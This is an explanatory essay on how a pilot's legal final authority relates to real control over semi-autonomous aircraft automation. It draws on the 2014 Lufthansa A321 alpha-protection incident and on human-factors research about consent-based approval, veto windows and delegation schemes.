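# The pilot's final authority over semi-autonomous aircraft

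## What final authority means for a pilot

Every flight has a pilot in command, who is legally responsible for the aircraft's operation and safety even when someone else is handling the controls. The law also gives this pilot final authority, the right to overrule both other people and the aircraft's automation. But software now does much of the flying, and on some aircraft it can override the pilot's control inputs, which can make this legal right hard to exercise.

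A Lufthansa crew faced this problem on 5 November 2014. Their Airbus A321 was flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 passengers aboard and the first officer at the controls. The aircraft has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411*, one sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees eight minutes into the flight, and a second stuck at 4.6 degrees a minute later. The captain then noticed that the stall protection bands on the flight display had risen abnormally, and the first officer reduced the rate of climb. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, the German accident investigation bureau, the first officer saw an irregularity on the airspeed scale shortly before the aircraft reached 31,000 feet and disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft began to descend.

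The A321 has envelope protection, flight-control software that stops or resists inputs that would take the aircraft past its aerodynamic or structural limits. One part, alpha protection, guards against a stall, the loss of lift that follows when the angle of attack grows too large. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* explains that when the measured angle passes a threshold, the software stores the current trim setting as the nose-up limit. From then on, the pilot uses the sidestick to request a particular angle of attack, and pulling it fully back produces only the largest angle the software permits. On the Lufthansa flight, over Spain, the software was working from false readings and pitched the nose down.

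The aircraft lost 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. BFU (2015) reported that normal sidestick inputs could not end the protection. It ended when the crew switched off two of the three air data units, the computers that supply measurements to the flight controls. This put the flight controls into "alternate law", a reduced mode of the software. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that Airbus sent the same remedy to all operators of the A320 family on 8 December, with a warning that pulling back on the stick might not stop the descent.

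### The legal rule

The international rule is in ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), which is Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of civil aviation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator, or in general aviation the owner, puts in command and charges with the safe conduct of the flight. This pilot is responsible for operating the aircraft by the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The pilot may depart from the rules only where safety makes it absolutely necessary.

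These rules apply without exception over the high seas, but over a country's territory, that country's own rules prevail where the two conflict. The American rule is section 91.3 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, and eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* gives its current wording. The rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and gives that pilot "final authority" over how to do so. In an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule of the same part of the regulations, to the extent the emergency requires. The pilot must later send the regulator a written report if asked.

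ICAO's exception applies when breaking the rules is necessary for safety, while the American one requires an emergency that calls for immediate action. In practice, both let a pilot leave an assigned altitude first and explain later. *Who's the Boss*, a plain-language account from the American pilots' association AOPA, calls this permission in advance to break the rules and compares it with the powers of captains in the days of sail. For airlines, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also gives the pilot in command full control and authority "without limitation" over the other crew members and their duties.

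All of these provisions settle disputes between people, or between a person and a rulebook. A captain may overrule a first officer or disregard a traffic rule, but this legal authority does not change how alpha protection works or move a control surface. Neither text's provisions on the pilot in command require the aircraft's designer to build the controls so that the pilot's decision takes effect.

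### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

When people say that the captain "is in control", they mean several things at once. Beller, Flemisch and colleagues, in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, treat ability, authority, control and responsibility as four separate concepts for designing systems that people and machines operate together. In a cockpit, ability is what a pilot or a machine can do with the skill, information and time available. Authority is what the pilot or machine is allowed to do, control is what it is doing to the aircraft at this moment, and responsibility is what it must answer for afterwards.

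During the descent near Pamplona, the crew had legal authority and responsibility, but the software controlled the pitch. Its ability to do so was poor because two of its three sensors were sending it an unchanging reading. Responsibility could not pass to the software along with control, because a regulator or court cannot hold a program accountable. The question of who is liable when a pilot could not have prevented the outcome comes later.

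The opposite mismatch occurs when a pilot has the right to take over but lacks the ability. Hours of monitoring can leave pilots out of the loop, meaning that they no longer follow the situation well enough to step in. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates the same four concepts to autonomy, accountability and the wider idea of meaningful human control. For a pilot who supervises a machine, the narrower term "meaningful oversight" is enough. It means oversight by someone with the information, time, skill and means to change the outcome. A pilot can have legal authority without having any of these.

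### From autopilot to a machine that plans

"Semi-autonomous" covers everything between an aircraft that a pilot flies entirely by hand and one that needs no pilot at all. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a study for NASA, traces this range back to a stabilising device that Hiram Maxim patented in 1891, before the first powered flight. By the 1930s pilots considered autopilots essential on long journeys. Digital computers later made onboard navigation and performance management possible, and the Airbus A320 combined electronic flight controls with envelope protection. The McDonnell-Douglas MD-11, new when Billings wrote, rearranged its own subsystems after certain hardware failures and adjusted the aircraft and engines according to what it inferred the pilots were trying to do.

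Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish automation from autonomy. An automated process replaces routine manual work with a fixed sequence of steps, as a washing machine does. An autonomous system assesses a situation, makes a plan and chooses. They consider even a sophisticated cruise missile automatic, because people made all the choices before launch. So an autopilot holding 31,000 feet is automatic, while a system that detects a failing engine, picks an airport and flies there has some autonomy. A machine's autonomy is also relative to a particular person and goal. The system that picks the airport may still need the pilot's permission to turn.

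A system's position on this scale does not show how much authority it has. Alpha protection is simpler than a route planner, since it applies a fixed rule to a measured angle, yet it overrode two qualified pilots' control of pitch. A planner that accounts for weather, fuel and runway length has no authority over the aircraft if it can only make suggestions.

### Ten levels of supervisory control

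A better-known scale deals with this second matter, how much the machine may do before a person has a say. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1970s for what he called supervisory control, in which a person directs a machine that does the direct work. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, reproduce it as ten levels. In paraphrase:

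1. The machine gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. It offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves (management by consent).
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts (a veto window).
7. It acts, and then always informs the person (management by exception).
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
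9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines.
10. It chooses and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Most arguments about the pilot's final authority concern levels 5, 6 and 7, which differ in what happens when the pilot does nothing. At level 5, the machine does not act without the pilot's approval. At level 6, it acts if the pilot does not respond in time, which is called its timeout default. At level 7, it begins the action before the pilot learns of it, so the pilot can only interrupt the action or, if possible, reverse it. The pilot can formally hold final authority at any of these levels, but exercising it takes more work at each successive level, from withholding approval at level 5 to noticing the action, judging it wrong and undoing it at level 7.

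Dekker and Woods, who were studying air traffic controllers, object that the scale leaves open how the supervisor should judge when to step in or hand back. They distinguish an anomaly, a departure from normal in the process itself, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is handling the process is not handling it well. The rising protection bands on the A321 were an anomaly. To call them an exception, the captain would have had to judge what the flight-control software was going to do about them, which is much harder to see on a display.

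Tessier and Dehais add that a few fixed levels of autonomy cannot fit the variety of situations in a mission, and that such scales come without rules for moving between levels. Someone must have the right to change the level. If only the machine can change it, it can react faster than a person could, but the operator cannot take over at will when its behaviour looks wrong. If only the person can change it, a slow or mistaken operator makes matters worse. Tessier and Dehais think a mixed arrangement is the most promising, but point out that it leaves open who has priority when the two disagree.

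It is also difficult to give a whole aircraft a single level of automation, because a level describes one function and an airliner runs many at once. In the climb out of Bilbao, the autopilot was flying at the crew's direction, and the pilots could disconnect it at any time. Alpha protection, in the same flight controls, could act without their approval.

### Three grades of authority over the elevator

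Tessier and Dehais therefore ask about authority over one particular resource at a time. The elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, makes a good example. On their definition, one agent (a pilot or a machine) has authority over the elevator with respect to another if it can control the elevator to the other's detriment. This authority comes in three grades, each stronger than the one before:

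- Access: the agent can use the elevator to pursue a goal.
- Pre-emption: the agent can take the elevator, as soon as it needs it, from the agent now controlling it.
- Control guarantee: once the agent has the elevator, the other cannot take it away by pre-emption.

Authority in this sense always holds between a pair. A pilot may be able to pre-empt the autopilot and be unable to pre-empt the envelope protection, although all three work the same surface. Within a pair, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a control guarantee for the machine removes the pilot's power of pre-emption. The combinations behave quite differently:

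| Pilot's grade | Machine's grade | What happens to the elevator |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it until they release it; the other waits |
| Pre-emption | Access | The pilot can take it from the machine, and the machine cannot take it back |
| Pre-emption | Pre-emption | Each can take it from the other, again and again |
| No access | Control guarantee | The machine keeps it, whatever the pilot does |

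Tessier and Dehais call the first combination cooperation. They call the third competition and regard it as inefficient or even dangerous. Their experiments on how such a conflict affects an operator's attention are covered with the mechanics of overriding. A contest is any act by which a pilot disputes what the machine proposes or does, whether by rejecting a plan or overpowering the autopilot. An override is a contest that takes control from the machine, by force on the controls, a switch or a command. It requires pre-emption, because a pilot with only access can just ask for control and wait.

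The A321's pilots were in two of these relationships within about a minute. The first officer had pre-emption over the autopilot and turned it off with one action. The sidestick gave the pilots neither pre-emption nor a guarantee against alpha protection. It still had some effect, as a request within the limits the software set, so their position was somewhat better than the bottom row of the table, but in the worst case that difference disappears. In the weeks after the flight, the European Union's aviation safety regulator ordered changes to the flight manuals of the A320, A330 and A340. Its directive, quoted in AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), describes a continuous nose-down order that a pilot may be unable to stop "even in the full aft position" of the stick.

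So a pilot can have final authority in law without guaranteed control of the elevator, which makes the aircraft climb or descend. The crew could still override the air data units, and they regained control of the elevator indirectly by switching two of them off. That power is useful only to a pilot who knows about it.

### What a pilot needs in order to command

Billings starts from the law, under which the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Federal rules give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority to meet that responsibility. From this he derives principles for what he calls human-centred automation, meaning automation that works cooperatively with people towards stated objectives. The first principle is that the human operator must be in command, and the others set out what that requires.

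To command effectively, the pilot must be involved. For Billings, involvement can mean flying by hand or managing the people and machines to which the pilot has passed control, but it must be an active role rather than just watching. To be involved, the pilot must be continually informed about the state and progress of the flight. Without that information, he writes, involvement "becomes random". The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, because flight-critical computers are likely to fail in unpredicted ways at unpredictable times. Monitoring requires predictable automation, because a pilot recognises a fault by comparing what the machine does with a mental picture of what it normally does.

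The automation should also monitor the pilot, because people fail too. The pilot must know what the automation is set to do, and the automation must have information about the pilot's intentions, or the monitoring is useless. Billings cites an Indian Airlines A320 that crashed while landing at Bangalore. A check for malfunctions would have found none, because the automation was working as its designers intended, but in a mode incompatible with safe flight.

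His reasons for keeping a person in command are partly legal and partly about ability. He argued that people can pick out signals in noise, reason under uncertainty and cope with failures that no designer foresaw, while computers could do so only in narrow and well-understood domains. He was describing the computers of 1991, so this part of his case becomes dated as computers improve. Inagaki and Sheridan don't accept his conclusion. They hold that whether the human must have final authority depends on the context, because human capabilities are limited too.

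Pilots need information to exercise command. Billings cites the China Airlines 747 accident off San Francisco, in which the automation was working at its limit and either it gave no warning or the crew did not detect it. A pilot in that position has the authority to intervene but sees no reason to. On the A321, the captain saw the protection bands rise, and the crew knew soon enough that something was wrong. To act on it, they also needed to know that frozen sensors could trigger the protection and that a pair of switches, not the stick, would stop it.

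## Machines that ask before they act

Under management by consent, the machine waits for the pilot's approval before it acts. This gives the pilot more say than any other arrangement in which the machine chooses a single plan and carries it out. But in simulator tests, airline pilots often approved actions without knowing everything those actions would do.

### From clearance to execution

Airline pilots already work this way when a clearance reaches them by datalink. A clearance is an instruction or permission from air traffic control, for example to descend, to hold over a point or to follow a new route. Controllers traditionally speak it over the radio. With datalink they send it as text, and on many aircraft the crew can load that text straight into the flight management computer (FMC), which stores the planned route and altitudes and guides the autopilot along them. On a typical Boeing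 airliner the steps are these:

1. The clearance appears on a cockpit screen, and the pilots read it.
2. They load it, and the FMC converts it into a modified flight plan. This is the machine's proposal.
3. The FMC displays the proposal as a dashed line on the map and as a list of waypoints, altitudes and speeds. The old plan stays active.
4. The pilots compare the proposal with the clearance, the charts and the aircraft's present position and altitude.
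5. They accept or reject the clearance in a reply to the controller, and they execute or erase the modified plan in the FMC.
6. Once they execute the plan, the autopilot flies it if they have coupled it to the FMC.

Step 5 contains two separate approvals. The crew commits to the clearance by replying to the controller, and puts the FMC's version of it into effect by pressing the execute key. That version may differ from the clearance, so a crew can be right to accept the clearance but wrong to execute the FMC's version.

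Datalink clearances are also getting longer. L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026) lists new routes, holding instructions, weather deviations and free-text advisories among the messages coming to American en-route airspace. One of the holding messages has six blanks for the controller to fill: the position, the altitude, the inbound track, the direction of the turns, the type of leg and the time at which to expect further clearance. The pilot has to catch any error in these before approving the clearance.

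### What pilots say they want

Wesley Olson, a United States Air Force officer, and Nadine Sarter, his doctoral supervisor at the University of Illinois, asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical.

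The shift makes sense from the pilot's side. Reading and approving a proposal takes attention, which is scarce in a busy descent, and a mistake in an unimportant task does little harm. But the shift also means that pilots least want to be asked when they are busiest, and the simulator study that followed found that their approval is worth least then.

In the same survey, 78.2 percent of respondents said their automation had surprised them at some point, and many said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) cites Olson's work with Sarter, which found that more than 75 percent of the problems pilots reported with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. So a pilot who dislikes the machine's plan can usually take the controls, but may struggle to get a better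 plan into the computer.

### Eight descents with something wrong

Pilots who prefer to be asked for consent may still not use it well. To test this, Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, either in the clearance or in how the automation carried it out. A pilot who noticed the conflict could refuse the action or step in.

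*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), an earlier account of the research, describes the types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation does something the pilot does not expect. The table gives an example of each.

| Conflict | What is wrong | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
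| Inappropriate goal | The clearance clashes with a regulation or another constraint on the flight | The new speed exceeds a limit that applies at that altitude |
| Impossible goal | The clearance does not fit the aircraft's current state | An aircraft at 9,000 feet receives a clearance to descend to 11,000 feet |
| Machine does less than expected | The automation carries out only part of the clearance | The new route loads without its departure procedure |
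| Machine does more than expected | The automation makes a further change | A change of runway also deletes altitude limits |
| Machine acts in an unexpected way | The automation does the task by an undesirable method | The descent starts far earlier than the pilot would start it |

The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the faulty actions go ahead. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot can find a goal conflict by thinking about the wording of the clearance, but finding an implementation conflict also requires inspecting what the FMC has produced from it.

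The setting may even have made errors easier to detect than they are in service. Something was wrong on each of the eight flights, whereas most clearances on an ordinary day are sound, and a pilot who has just met several faulty ones has reason to check the next more carefully. But the study covers only one aircraft type with 1990s displays, so it cannot give a general rate at which pilots miss errors.

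### Why the extra action gets through

Suppose a crew has planned a descent to one runway, with several altitude limits along the way, and the controller moves them to a parallel runway. Olson explains that on the 757 and many other Boeing aircraft, when the crew changes the runway in the FMC, the software deletes the altitude limits from the stored descent. Its designers assumed that a change of runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. When the new runway is parallel, the limits still apply, and the controller expects the crew to meet them.

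The crew see that the new runway is in the plan, so they execute the plan and may then miss an altitude limit they do not know they deleted. Crews have also met this problem in service. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which crews report safety incidents in confidence, has warned that changing the runway may cause the flight management computer (FMC) to drop earlier altitude restrictions.

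Olson attributes such misses to the way pilots monitor highly automated aircraft. They now check particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments in a regular pattern. This works for actions the pilot has requested. But a pilot who has asked only for a new runway has no reason to look at the altitude limits, so the check doesn't cover an unrequested deletion of those limits.

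The display could make up for this by drawing attention to the change, but in these cases it did not. The FMC holds a great deal of data and shows only a small part at a time, so the pilot has to know that a piece of information matters and remember which page it is on. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the right page still missed the error. He blames the page's cluttered layout and similar-looking numbers.

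Time pressure makes both problems worse. People in a hurry use less of the available information, give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to settle on one approach, according to a review of research that Olson cites. He gives the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, as an example. The crew were short of time after accepting an unexpected straight-in approach. When they were cleared directly to a point named Rozo, they entered "R" in the FMC, but in its database that letter stood for a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft nearly reversed course while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were far off course.

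In his dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection, presumably because pilots look less hard at instructions from a reliable source. Low trust in the automation also contributed, although suspicious pilots might be expected to check more. This may be because pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about what it normally does. Detection did not simply improve with experience. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft were the least likely to notice that an automated datalink system was behaving wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough in service to replace it.

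### Errors that two pilots can miss

Pilots also miss cases in which the machine leaves out something they asked for and expected. A safety alert from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes 20 incidents at Teterboro, a New Jersey airport close to Newark. After receiving a UM79, a datalink message that revises the route, crews must reload the departure procedure by hand. In these incidents, aircraft flew straight into the arrival corridor for Newark, and the FAA concluded that the probable cause was the crews' failure to reload the procedure. The message already carried several prompts to load the new information, so adding text to a clearance does not ensure that a crew will act on it.

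A second pilot provides limited protection. In Flight USA reprinted a report from an airline crew who received a revised departure by datalink before take-off. When they pressed the load prompt, the old departure stayed in the flight management computer with a gap in the route. One pilot then entered the new departure by hand and left out a section. The pilots later reviewed the route together, but neither saw the mistake. Olson points out that the second crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots share much the same picture of the aircraft and its automation.

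Automatic loading prevents such typing errors, but it can also lead pilots to think less about the clearance. In the 1999 simulator study, pilots whose clearances loaded automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some pilots intervened late or started troubleshooting the autopilot, which was following the clearance.

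By contrast, an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that crews may catch unacceptable clearances better with automatic programming than with manual programming. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, sent crews such clearances and recorded whether they noticed. Olson explains mixed results like these by arguing that automation frees pilots to think about the route as a whole but reduces their knowledge of the details. Which effect is larger depends on how much work the system saves and how much information it hides. The freed attention may matter more when a clearance sends the aircraft towards a storm, while a pilot who has just been working with the numbers can more easily catch an impossible altitude.

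### What informed approval requires

To give informed approval, the pilot must judge whether the clearance suits the flight and whether the machine's plan carries out only that clearance. To judge the plan, the pilot needs to see every change it makes, including any that nobody asked for. The pilot also needs a prior idea of what the plan should contain, and enough time to compare the two. Refusing must be practical as well. If rejecting a plan means programming another by hand during a busy descent, the pilot has a reason to accept a doubtful one.

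Olson's proposals for displays follow from the failures. The automation should show what it is doing and why, and it should announce changes before they take effect, since a pilot may be unable to correct them afterwards. Colour, brightness or sound should draw attention to an important change, especially when the details are on a page the pilot would have to open. When a pilot has to combine several numbers, a picture is often easier to judge. Olson mentions vertical situation displays, which draw the planned descent from the side, so a pilot could see the shape of the new descent without reading a column of altitudes.

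Olson and Sarter compared graphic and text displays of clearances. In the summary of his dissertation, Olson names conflict type, time pressure and trust as factors in poor detection. He does not list display format, so replacing text with a picture may not be enough if the picture doesn't mark what has changed. Cha and Funk proposed a more ambitious "agenda manager", which inferred the pilot's goals from the pilot's words and actions and compared them with the automation's goals to find conflicts. Olson judged it only partly successful.

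Pilots can also protect their own judgement by making a decision before they consider the machine's recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) studied how 32 professional pilots used a decision aid when they had to consider diverting. Some deliberately ignored its recommendations until they had reached their own decision. This lets pilots compare the recommendation with their own choice, but it takes up some of the time the aid was supposed to save. An experiment by Layton, Smith and McCoy, which Olson cites, shows the risk of skipping this step. Their flight-planning aid did not consider where hazardous weather was heading, and pilots often followed its risky suggestions.

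### Contracts made before take-off

If a pilot has too little time to judge each proposal in flight, one answer is to give some of the consent earlier. A British defence project, the Cognitive Cockpit, developed a scheme for this called PACT, short for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, describe it as "contractual autonomy", a term they adapted from cooperative air defence. The pilot makes a contract with the automation for each task, fixing how far the computer may go without asking. There are six levels:

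| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | At call | Advises when asked | Asks for advice and keeps full authority |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3 | In support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4 | Direct support | Acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revokes the action if necessary |
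| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Can interrupt |

Level 3 is management by consent in the ordinary sense. At levels 4 and 5 the computer can act without fresh approval, but the pilot has agreed to this beforehand. Tasks can be at different levels at the same time. The pilot can keep standard settings, choose levels while planning the mission, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick. The pilot can also agree to rules that change the level automatically.

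One task in the project's demonstration was releasing chaff, the metal strips that a military aircraft drops to confuse enemy radar. The default was level 5, so the computer could release chaff without asking. Under certain conditions, such as when less than 30 percent of the chaff remained, the contract allowed the level to fall, but only to 4, 2 or 0. The pilot could look up the conditions for each change. In effect, the pilot had decided before the flight that speed mattered most while chaff was plentiful and that a person should have more say once it ran low.

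A contract made before take-off saves work when the pilot has least time for it, because one decision during planning replaces a series of approvals under threat. But the pilot has to foresee which circumstances will matter and describe them in terms that the computer can measure. It is easy to measure whether less than 30 percent of the chaff is left, but hard to determine whether the aircraft will need it on the way home. The pilot must also remember the contract, which may take effect hours after it was made. Olson notes that people are less likely to detect an error when the delay between an input and its effect is longer.

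Rules that change the level automatically also depend on what the system can detect about the pilot. Taylor and colleagues proposed using PACT against spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. The system would monitor the pilot's brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls, as well as the aircraft's flight path. If a pilot recognised the disorientation but could not overcome it, the flight recovery system would move from level 3 to level 4 and act unless the pilot revoked the action. Disorientation is harder to detect when pilots do not know they have it, which Taylor and colleagues call the most dangerous condition. These pilots may look relaxed and behave normally, so monitoring them gives only weak signs of trouble. The system then has to rely on the flight path, and for this case the proposal includes only warnings,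 advice and a ground-avoidance system that acts with the pilot's authorisation.

Earlier plans for a "safety net" would have let the computer override an incapacitated pilot, an idea that Taylor and colleagues say "proved hard to sell". Prior contracts avoid part of the objection because the pilot has agreed to the intervention, but there is limited evidence that they would work. The project demonstrated its decision support in a scenario with a sudden threat and a heavy mental load. For disorientation, Taylor and colleagues worked through a mission storyboard, which can expose gaps in the rules but cannot measure how a disoriented pilot would respond.

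### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, two human-factors researchers, proposed another form of delegation, which they compared to a sports team's playbook. A team names each rehearsed play, so one call can start a complicated movement that the players then adapt to their opponents. An operator can likewise call a named plan, such as searching an area, and let the machine work out the steps. The operator can also specify some details, such as the route or a place to avoid. Each added detail takes more work but makes the machine's behaviour easier to predict, because it leaves the machine fewer choices.

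The Cognitive Cockpit had a similar "tasking interface". According to Taylor and colleagues, it let pilots delegate tasks to the automation much as they would to another skilled crew member, by stating goals, tasks, partial plans or constraints. The pilot and the software needed a shared model of the tasks so that both interpreted instructions the same way. Pilots could also group tasks into plays and give the group a PACT level.

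A PACT contract may take effect in a situation that the pilot has never seen, whereas the pilot calls a play during the flight and can judge whether the moment is right. But someone still had to design the play in advance and anticipate the situations in which pilots would use it. A "divert" play might select an airport, load a route and prepare the descent, replacing several approvals with one. If its designers did not allow for a closed runway, the pilot has to notice the problem while the play is under way.

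Changing the runway in the FMC resembles a very small play. One entry by the pilot both changes the runway and deletes the old altitude limits, because the designers assumed that the two actions belong together. Pilots who did not know about the deletion approved it. A larger play creates more opportunities for this kind of mistake, and a pilot who reviews every step before calling the play loses much of the time it was meant to save. Crews can do some of that review on the ground by rehearsing the plays, but a rehearsal covers only the situations that someone thought to include.

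## Machines that act unless the pilot objects in time

Under management by consent, an overloaded pilot can delay an urgent action by not answering. A veto window prevents this because the machine acts unless the pilot objects in time. The pilot no longer has to approve every good proposal, but a bad one takes effect unless the pilot notices and rejects it before the window closes.

### The parts of a veto window

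In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell describe a simulator in which one person supervises four drones attacking air defences. In its most automated version, the drones arm and fire their weapons unless the operator vetoes the action. The table divides this arrangement into six parts.

| Part | What the designer must decide | In the drone simulator |
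|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What opens the window | An arming or firing action is due under the schedule and the rules of engagement |
| Announcement | How the operator learns of the action | A box appears beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing |
| Clock | How long the operator has | Up to 30 seconds |
| Default | What happens if nobody responds | The drone arms or fires |
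| Means of stopping | How the operator objects | A veto through the box |
| Reversal | Whether anyone can undo the action | Nobody can call back a weapon after its release |

If the countdown starts when the message appears, a pilot looking out of the window loses some of the time to object before reading it. Starting the countdown only when the pilot acknowledges the message would solve this, but then a pilot who never acknowledges it blocks the action, just as under management by consent.

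The pilot must be able to stop the action within the time allowed. Pressing a button on the control column takes far less time than searching through menus. The designer also has to decide how long a veto lasts. If the machine repeats the proposal a minute later, the pilot has to keep rejecting it or program an alternative, and reprogramming caused most of the override problems in Olson's survey work.

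A short window to object does less harm if the pilot can easily undo the action. An aircraft that has turned away from a storm can turn back, using some extra fuel and time, but a crew cannot recover dumped fuel. Undoing an action also takes time, so a descent that the pilot could reverse at 30,000 feet may be irreversible close to a mountain.

### What silence can mean

When the time to object runs out without a response, the machine has recorded only that nobody objected. The pilot may have read the proposal and agreed with it, or may have been dealing with another failure, missed the message or lost consciousness.

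The same ambiguity arose with the overloaded operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator. One deliberately attended to two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four and missed six targets, at one point leaving a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before realising that it had stopped following its plan. Software that only counts commands could not distinguish the first operator's choice to leave drones without commands from the second's oversight.

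A pilot's silence is evidence that the machine's proposal is right only to the extent that the pilot is paying attention. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the machine's proposals are wrong, and that an attentive pilot stops four out of five of the wrong ones and none of the good ones. About 1 percent of the unopposed proposals are then wrong. If the pilot is too busy to read any proposals, 5 percent of the unopposed ones are wrong, so silence is no evidence that a proposal is right.

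A separate "seen" button would help distinguish a missed message from one the pilot has read. But it would not show whether the pilot agrees or is still deciding, and a busy pilot may press it by reflex. Concluding that a pilot is incapacitated requires stronger evidence than one unanswered message. The next section covers systems already in service for unresponsive pilots.

### Choosing what happens by default

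A machine that receives no answer can carry out its proposal, keep the aircraft in its present state or go to a safe fallback. Each default suits a different risk:

| Default on silence | When it is suitable | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the proposal | Delay is dangerous, and the action is usually right or easy to undo | A wrong proposal takes effect because the pilot was busy |
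| Keep the present state | The aircraft is safe as it is, and a wrong action would do serious or permanent harm | The present state becomes unsafe while the machine waits |
| Go to a safe fallback | Both the proposal and the present course are risky without a pilot's decision | The fallback is safe only for a limited time or in certain places |

A designer can decide whether the machine should carry out an unopposed proposal or keep the present state by comparing two expected harms. The expected harm of acting is the chance that the proposal is wrong multiplied by the harm of carrying it out, and that of not acting is the chance that it is right multiplied by the harm of doing nothing. Suppose an unopposed proposal has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If a needless turn causes 1 unit of harm and flying into a storm causes 20, the expected harm is 0.05 for turning and 19 for continuing,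 so the machine should turn. If releasing a weapon wrongly causes 100 units and missing a legitimate target causes 2, the expected harm is 5 for firing and 1.9 for holding fire, so the machine should hold fire.

Cummings and Mitchell similarly thought that letting a machine act unless the pilot objects in time might be unacceptable where a mistake would have very serious consequences, as when releasing weapons, but more appropriate for reconnaissance.

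If the system keeps the present state when the pilot doesn't respond, the arrangement is management by consent with a deadline, because the proposed action still needs the pilot's approval. Keeping the present state can also be risky because the aircraft keeps moving. At 450 knots, it covers two and a half nautical miles in a 20-second response window.

A fallback can give the pilot more time to decide. An aircraft might stop descending and hold its altitude while the machine keeps trying to get the pilot's attention. But level flight is dangerous if there is high ground ahead, and an aircraft can circle safely only while it has enough fuel. The best fallback therefore changes during the flight. A contract like PACT could set a different fallback for each phase, but the pilot would have to remember which one applied before deciding that a message could wait.

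### How long the window must be

The window for objecting must give the pilot time to notice the message, understand the proposal, decide whether to object and operate the control that stops it. It must also close early enough for the action to work. If a machine detects a problem 45 seconds before an avoiding turn must be complete, and the turn takes 10 seconds, the window can last at most 35 seconds.

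An illustrative model of pilots' response times can help assess whether 35 seconds is enough. It assumes that the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so most responses come fairly quickly but a few take much longer. It also assumes a median of 8 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 for the logarithms. The share of pilots who have not answered after *t* seconds is then 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/8)/0.6), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

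| Length of window | Pilots who have not answered |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | about 78% |
| 10 seconds | about 35% |
| 15 seconds | about 15% |
| 20 seconds | about 6% |
| 30 seconds | about 1.4% |
| 40 seconds | about 0.4% |

A 10-second window is longer than the median response time of 8 seconds, but it is too short for about one pilot in three. About 32 seconds would give 99 percent of pilots time to answer, which just fits within the 35 seconds available. But heavy workload could slow everyone down. If it doubled the median to 16 seconds, about 35 percent of pilots would fail to answer within 20 seconds.

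The designer should also measure how long pilots take to respond to proposals they ought to reject. A pilot may need only a glance to agree with a familiar route but several checks to find an error in an unfamiliar one. If most of the proposals tested are good, the average response time could make the objection window look long enough when it is too short for the bad ones.

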